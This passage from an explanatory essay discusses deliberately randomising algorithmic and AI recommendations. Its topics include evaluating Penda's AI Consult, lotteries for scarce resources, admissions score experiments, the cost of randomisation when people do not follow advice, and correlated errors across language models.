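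The method does not fit AI Consult well. Clinicians who had used the tool wrote better first drafts, so they may have treated patients differently even when it raised no concerns. The tool also influences the clinicians' notes that it checks, whereas Chen and Oberst assume that a model's inputs do not depend on which model the clinician has. Penda could still run a newer model on the control group's notes and see how often its warnings differ from GPT-4o's. If they rarely differ, the trial's results probably still apply. But if only the new model warns about a certain kind of visit, Penda has no record of how clinicians respond to that warning.

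## Proposals to vary recommendations on purpose

The random differences in who got AI Consult's advice ended with Penda's trial. A clinic network could keep such differences permanently by choosing a small share of its software's recommendations at random. Each year's records would then include comparable patients whose clinicians got different advice. Some researchers want lasting randomness in algorithmic decisions for the sake of fairness instead.

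### Lotteries for scarce goods

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, consider goods that more people deserve than can have, such as jobs, kidneys and places on training schemes. They follow the philosopher John Broome's view that a person has a claim to a good if it is owed to them as a matter of fairness. Suppose one kidney patient has a 51% chance of surviving and another has 49%. If a hospital always chooses the patient with the better chance of surviving, the second patient has no chance of getting the kidney, although their claims are nearly equal. Broome proposes a weighted lottery, which gives better odds to people with stronger claims but some chance to everyone with a claim.

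Their second reason is that predictions of who deserves a good are uncertain. They tested this on Swiss records of unemployed people, using models that predict who will stay out of work for at least a year. If a job programme took the 25% of people with the highest predicted risk, only about 63% would have stayed out of work that long. Giving half the places to the people at highest risk and filling the rest by lottery from people near the cut-off lowered that figure by just 0.8%. They also tested a version in which they retrained a model 11 times on different parts of the data. Anyone selected by all 11 versions got a place, and the others entered a lottery weighted by how many versions had selected them. With one type of model, this put 32% of the places into the lottery and lowered the success rate from 64.3% to 64.1%.

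Lotteries also help people whom every decision-maker would otherwise reject. In one simulation with at least three decision-makers, a partial lottery that lowered expected success by 2% reduced the share of people rejected everywhere by more than 20%.

### A separate argument from learning

Jain and colleagues argue for lotteries on grounds of fairness, which does not depend on anyone studying the results. They mention only briefly that decision-makers who always choose the same people cannot learn about the others. The fairness and learning arguments apply to different cases. In the 10,000-patient example, the hospital has enough of both treatments for everyone, so patients have no competing claims and fairness gives no reason to draw lots, but an evaluator still needs some patients on treatment B. Jain and colleagues also rule out lotteries in criminal justice, where a court must judge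 each defendant separately, so their argument does not support random bail recommendations.

Wilder and Welle (2024), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, make the case for learning. They give each applicant for a public service a known probability p of getting it. Applicants in greater need get a higher p, but nobody gets 0 or 1. If outcomes are equally variable with and without the service, an applicant's contribution to the uncertainty about its effect is proportional to

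1/p + 1/(1 − p)

This is 4 when p is 50%, about 11 when p is 90% and about 101 when p is 99%. Raising p from 50% to 90% therefore directs far more help to people in need with a moderate loss of statistical precision, while the last few percentage points reduce precision severely.

The researchers tested the idea on records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, covering 9,213 people eligible for housing assistance and 76,052 people released from jail. Their rules got help to 90% as many people heading for a bad outcome as the best possible targeting would have. At that level, estimating the average effect took 1.5 to 3 times as many people as an ordinary randomised trial. Comparing people just above and below a fixed cut-off would have taken 4 to 10 times as many, and would have covered only people near the cut-off. The people and their risk scores were real, but the researchers made up the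 effects of the services.

### Merit, accountability and public acceptance

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can be very unfair when claims differ greatly. If one patient would die without a medicine and another would lose a finger, the second should not get the medicine by luck. Jain and colleagues respond by settling the clear cases without a lottery and drawing lots only among people near the cut-off. This meets the objection, but it limits what an evaluator can learn, because people outside the lottery still have no chance of the opposite decision.

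Many research funders, including the Swiss National Science Foundation, already fund the best proposals, reject the worst and draw lots among those in between, according to *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026). The paper also cites evidence that under some existing lottery designs, a tiny change to one review can turn an ordinary selection into a lottery among all applicants. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) says that lotteries may also change what people submit, for example by encouraging riskier proposals.

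Random draws make accountability harder, because a person who loses gets no reason that concerns their own case and may suspect that an official chose the winner. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) describes New York City's school lottery, which combines priority rules with random numbers in a process that officials do not disclose to families. An organisation could publish the odds and store the random numbers, which would let an auditor repeat the draw and give evaluators the records they also need.

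A fixed rule can be arbitrary too. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 44% of people in a dataset on reoffending would get a different prediction from at least one other, similarly accurate model. A defendant in that group who asks for a reason should hear that the prediction depended partly on which model was chosen.

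Organisations also cannot rely on human inconsistency to supply the variation. Jain and colleagues point out that inconsistent human decisions do not spread chances according to people's claims, and that social biases concentrate bad outcomes on marginalised groups. Such decisions are also harder to evaluate because nobody knows how likely each person was to receive a given decision.

The public may dislike lotteries. Meyer and colleagues asked 358 US adults what should happen when two equally good models disagree about someone. Participants repeatedly chose between two methods of settling the disagreement. They chose to let a human expert decide 79.5% of the times that option was offered, and chose random selection 27.9% of the time, where 50% would indicate indifference. They were somewhat more open to random selection when little was at stake, and often suggested it themselves for flight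 upgrades. The survey presented random selection only as a way to settle disagreements, and support might be higher if the purpose were to find out which model was right.

### Scientists who share an AI

Random advice could also help people find better options. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, August 2026) simulates 100 scientists working on the same problem. Each research strategy consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions, and the value of each decision depends on several others. The AI can advise on ten of them, such as how to analyse data, but not on the other ten, such as how to work with patients. In each round, a scientist copies a successful colleague, asks the AI or tries changing one decision on their own, and keeps the result only if it is better.

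The study compared three kinds of AI. One gives everyone the settings of the most successful scientist. Another passes on the settings of a scientist picked at random from the most successful tenth. The third recommends the single change that would most improve the user's strategy, taking the whole strategy into account. The table compares each with having no AI.

| Advice | AI's decisions nearly independent of the rest | AI's decisions closely tied to the rest |
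|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | Helped, but less the more people used it | Little effect, harmful with heavy use |
| Random from the best tenth | Helped, even with heavy use | Little effect, harmful with heavy use |
| Personalised | Helped, slightly less than random advice when fully independent | Helped substantially |

Identical advice reduced the diversity of strategies by 25% on average. It brought early gains, but among scientists who could explore 15 of the 20 decisions themselves, these often turned into losses because everyone settled too soon on a mediocre strategy. Random advice delayed this convergence but could still be a poor fit for the user's other decisions, so only personalised advice helped when the two halves of the problem were closely linked.

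The personalised AI had access to each scientist's full strategy and the exact value of every possible change, which no real system has. A version that sometimes made mistakes did slightly worse, but the overall pattern was the same.

The simulated scientists also see immediately how good a strategy is, so they never need comparison cases to evaluate it. Random advice helps them search for strategies, which is different from helping a hospital learn which treatment works. The variation also disappeared in nearly all runs, because everyone ended up with the same strategy and a draw from the best tenth then produced the same advice every time. To keep having comparison cases, a hospital would have to continue recommending some options that no longer looked best.

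### Two scores for the same applicant

Different advice does not always lead to different decisions. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) varied the scores that admissions officers saw at a selective US university in 2022. They trained one model on the previous year's applications and another on the previous two years'. Both models predicted the probability of admission about equally well. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers used a virtual coin flip to choose which model's prediction to show, as a score from 1 to 10. Officers did not know which model the score came from.

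The models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. Among these 14,305 applicants, the university admitted about 4.4% of those whose higher score was shown and 4.0% of those whose lower score was shown. The difference of 0.42 percentage points has a standard error of 0.33, so it could be due to chance. The difference did not grow consistently when the two scores were further apart.

Lee and colleagues conclude that their data rule out effects above roughly one percentage point. For applicants with a 4% chance of admission, however, one point would be a quarter of that chance. The result may also depend on how the university used the scores, which helped officers decide where to focus but did not admit or reject anyone automatically. The experiment can't show whether officers ignored the scores or used them while discounting small differences.

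The design offers an ethical way to vary advice, because no applicant got a score from a model the researchers knew to be worse. They acknowledge that applicants still faced real consequences when the less favourable of their scores was shown.

### What it costs to randomise 5% of decisions

Suppose a system chooses between two options 100,000 times a year, people always follow its choice, and each option succeeds about half the time. Chance decides 5% of the cases, with equal odds, so 2,500 cases get each option. The 95% margin on the difference in success rates is

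1.96 × √(0.25/2,500 + 0.25/2,500) ≈ 2.8 percentage points

Suppose one option's success rate is 4 percentage points lower. If the system already prefers the better option, giving the worse one to 2,500 cases loses about 100 successes. If the system prefers the worse option, the draw gains about 100 successes, and switching to the better option afterwards would gain 4,000 a year.

An organisation could reduce the harm by randomising only near-ties, where the options differ by about 1 point.

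| True difference | Cases per option | Successes lost | 95% margin | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 2,500 | 100 | ±2.8 points | 81% |
| 1 point | 2,500 | 25 | ±2.8 points | 11% |
| 1 point | 40,000 | 400 | ±0.7 points | 81% |

If two options' success rates differ by 1 percentage point, trying each on 2,500 cases loses only 25 successes, but the sample is too small to show which option is better. Finding out would take 80,000 of the year's decisions and lose 400 successes. That is four times the loss from testing a 4-point difference, for an answer worth a quarter as much. Randomising near-ties is more useful as a check on the system's own predictions. If options that it rates 1 point apart really differ by 6 points, a test of 5,000 cases will almost certainly reveal the error.

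If the 5% are a random sample of all decisions, the other 95,000 cases are comparable with them. Using all 97,500 cases with the preferred option then reduces the margin from 2.8 points to 2.0, without varying any more recommendations.

How much 100 lost successes matter depends on what counts as a success. Showing a random video in a feed may lose a click, while each of Monedo's random loans probably lost about $80 on average.

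### When people can ignore the advice

Most AI systems only recommend actions, which people may or may not follow. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (Ma, Bastianello and colleagues, 2026) separates the recommended action r from the action a that a person takes, and describes compliance as a probability, P(a | r, x), where x is the situation. When a hospital randomises its advice, it knows the probability that it would recommend each treatment, but not the probability that a patient would receive it.

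As in the patent example, an analyst can handle this by grouping patients according to the randomly assigned advice and dividing the difference in outcomes between the groups by the difference in the share treated with B.

Suppose doctors follow the advice in 40% of cases and otherwise split evenly between the treatments. Then 70% of patients get B when the software recommends it, and 30% get it when the software recommends A. If B is 4 points worse, success rates in the two advice groups differ by only 1.6 points. Dividing by 0.4 recovers the 4-point difference but also multiplies the margin of error by 2.5.

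| Share of cases in which doctors adopt the advice | 95% margin with 5,000 randomised cases | Cases needed for ±2.8 points | Successes lost with that many cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | ±2.8 points | 5,000 | 100 |
| 80% | ±3.5 points | 7,800 | 125 |
| 40% | ±6.9 points | 31,000 | 250 |
| 10% | ±28 points | 500,000 | 1,000 |

Each ignored recommendation does no harm, but when compliance is weak, a study needs more cases to produce the same evidence. The admissions experiment is an extreme case. If a more favourable score really changes the decision for 0.42% of applicants, a study that used the scores to measure how admission affects later earnings would need more than 50,000 times as many applicants as one that admitted people by coin flip.

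The estimate also covers only people whose treatment the draw changed. *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (Lee, Sundberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes randomising applicants' priority on a waiting list for services such as housing, and the same limit applies. The draw shows the effect of housing only for people who would get it from a high-priority queue but not from a lower one, so the estimate leaves out people who would get a home from either queue.

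*Mind the Gap* (2023) notes that ordinary algorithmic advice cannot be used this way because it depends on the facts of the case, which may also affect the outcome.

Doctors might comply less if they knew that some recommendations were random, and might stop trusting the software if they found out only later. *Incentivizing Compliance with Algorithmic Instruments* (2021) proposes basing random recommendations partly on earlier results, so that people who ignore them at first gain a reason to follow them. More simply, when two options are nearly tied, the software could display a note that the evidence favours neither and then suggest one.

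### Using several different models

Organisations could also create variation without a lottery by using different models. But a hospital's choice of model may depend on its budget or its patients, which also affect outcomes. Nobody would know the probability that a given patient's doctor saw one model's advice rather than another's.

Different models may also give similar advice. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The researchers also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick a quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews,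 compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, found a similar pattern with models from ten providers in simulated hiring. They compared each raw model with its post-trained version, which had been trained further to make it useful to people. The share of applicants rejected by all ten models rose from 5.6% to 17.3% after post-training. This is probably partly because the post-trained models were better at recognising qualified applicants, so some of the lost variation was error. But eight of the ten also became less favourable to older applicants.

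An organisation can combine both methods by assigning models at random, as the university did. It then knows the probability of each recommendation and never has to use a model it believes to be worse. This produces comparison cases only where the models disagree, so if they all recommend the same wrong treatment, random assignment provides no alternative to compare it with.
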